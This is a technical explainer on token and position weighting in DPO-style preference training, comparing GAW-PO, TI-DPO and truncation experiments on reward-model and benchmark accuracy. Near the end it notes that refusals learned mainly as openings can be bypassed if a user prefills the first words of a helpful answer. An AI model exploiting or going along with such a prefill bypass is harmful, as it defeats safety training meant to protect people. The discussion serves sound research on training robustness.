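Uniform weights alone prevented the collapse, so most of the stability comes from a weaker penalty on the rejected response, as in DPO-Shift. Choosing the weights by gradient added 2.1 points, but more than half of that gain came from HumanEval+, where scores varied a lot between similar versions of the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single average over preferred responses with separate averages for two groups, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.01, but with four groups it was 75.63. GAW-PO no longer lost points on GPQA at this β, but both controls beat it slightly on Omega 500.

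Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation. Dutulescu and colleagues reduced it by measuring gradients in a small set of about 160 million added parameters instead of the whole model, but this still took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. A developer who trains once would need about 2.6 times as much computation as for DPO. A developer who tries many settings can reuse the weights, but the weights reflect the model before training and do not change as it learns.

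### Position as a weight

The simplest weights depend only on a token's position in the response. Truncating a response gives tokens before the cut a weight of 1 and later tokens a weight of 0. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated both responses in each pair to the first 50, 40, 33 or 25% of their tokens and kept the original label. They used three public datasets to train reward models based on Gemma 2B and DPO models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

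Qi and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly. With the Skywork dataset, accuracy was 75.85% after training on full responses, 75.88% on the first half of each response and 76.35% on the first 40%, but fell to 69.92% on the first quarter. With the RLHFlow dataset, accuracy rose from 65.96% on full responses to 72.16% on the first half, and dropped to 62.44% on the first third. They also report that DPO models trained on the first half or less did about as well as those trained on full responses, or better.

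These results show that the opening of a response often predicts which response the judge preferred, but not that the opening was the reason for the preference. If a capable model writes one response and a weak model the other, the first sentences may reveal which model wrote each, and the capable model is also more likely to end with the correct price for 12 pens. Training on the openings then teaches the capable model's way of starting an answer, but not how to calculate the price. The opening can also be long, since 40% of a 400-token response is 160 tokens.

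Qi and colleagues also measured how much a DPO model trained on full responses differed from its reference model. At each position in a generated response, they used 1,000 sampled tokens to estimate the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was largest in the early tokens and shrank as the response went on. Shao and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models.

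This may mean that preferences are mostly about openings, as Qi and colleagues suggest. It may also reflect the smaller gradients of later tokens, or later tokens may need less change. For example, if DPO has taught a model to begin "12 pens make 4 packs", the reference model would also continue with "so £8". In another experiment, Qi and colleagues let the DPO model write the first part of a response and the reference model the rest. They report that this gives a good balance between reward and distance from the reference model, which fits the idea that a good opening is often enough.

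Other methods reduce the weight gradually. With the γ^t weights of Shao and colleagues and γ = 0.9, the first 44 tokens have 99% of the total weight, and a token at position 100 has about 1/38,000 of the first token's weight. A γ closer to 1 spreads the weight over more tokens. The version of TI-DPO that Dutulescu and colleagues compare mixes its gradient-based weights with a bell-shaped curve over positions. Huang and colleagues object that weights based on position don't depend on what the tokens mean.

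Such weights leave behaviour late in a response mostly untrained. That behaviour changes only because the model shares parameters across positions and because its new openings influence what follows. This may be enough for a short reply whose first sentence sets its direction, but it is much less reliable when the trained model does not write the opening. For example, a model may have learned to refuse a harmful request mainly by starting with a refusal. If a user supplies the first words of a helpful answer, the model has to continue from a point where its probabilities have hardly changed.

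Long solutions have a similar problem, because a model can make its first mistake after hundreds of correct tokens. If both responses in a pair are cut before that point, the pair keeps its preference label, but the remaining text no longer contains the reason for it. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve test scores while moving models further from real human values.

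A finer pair can lose its whole gradient to a cut. This happens, for example, when a step pair has a shared prefix of 300 tokens and a developer cuts at 200 tokens from the start of the response. Counting from the divergence point would solve this for step pairs, but it would not help with independently written responses, which often differ in style long before the mistake.
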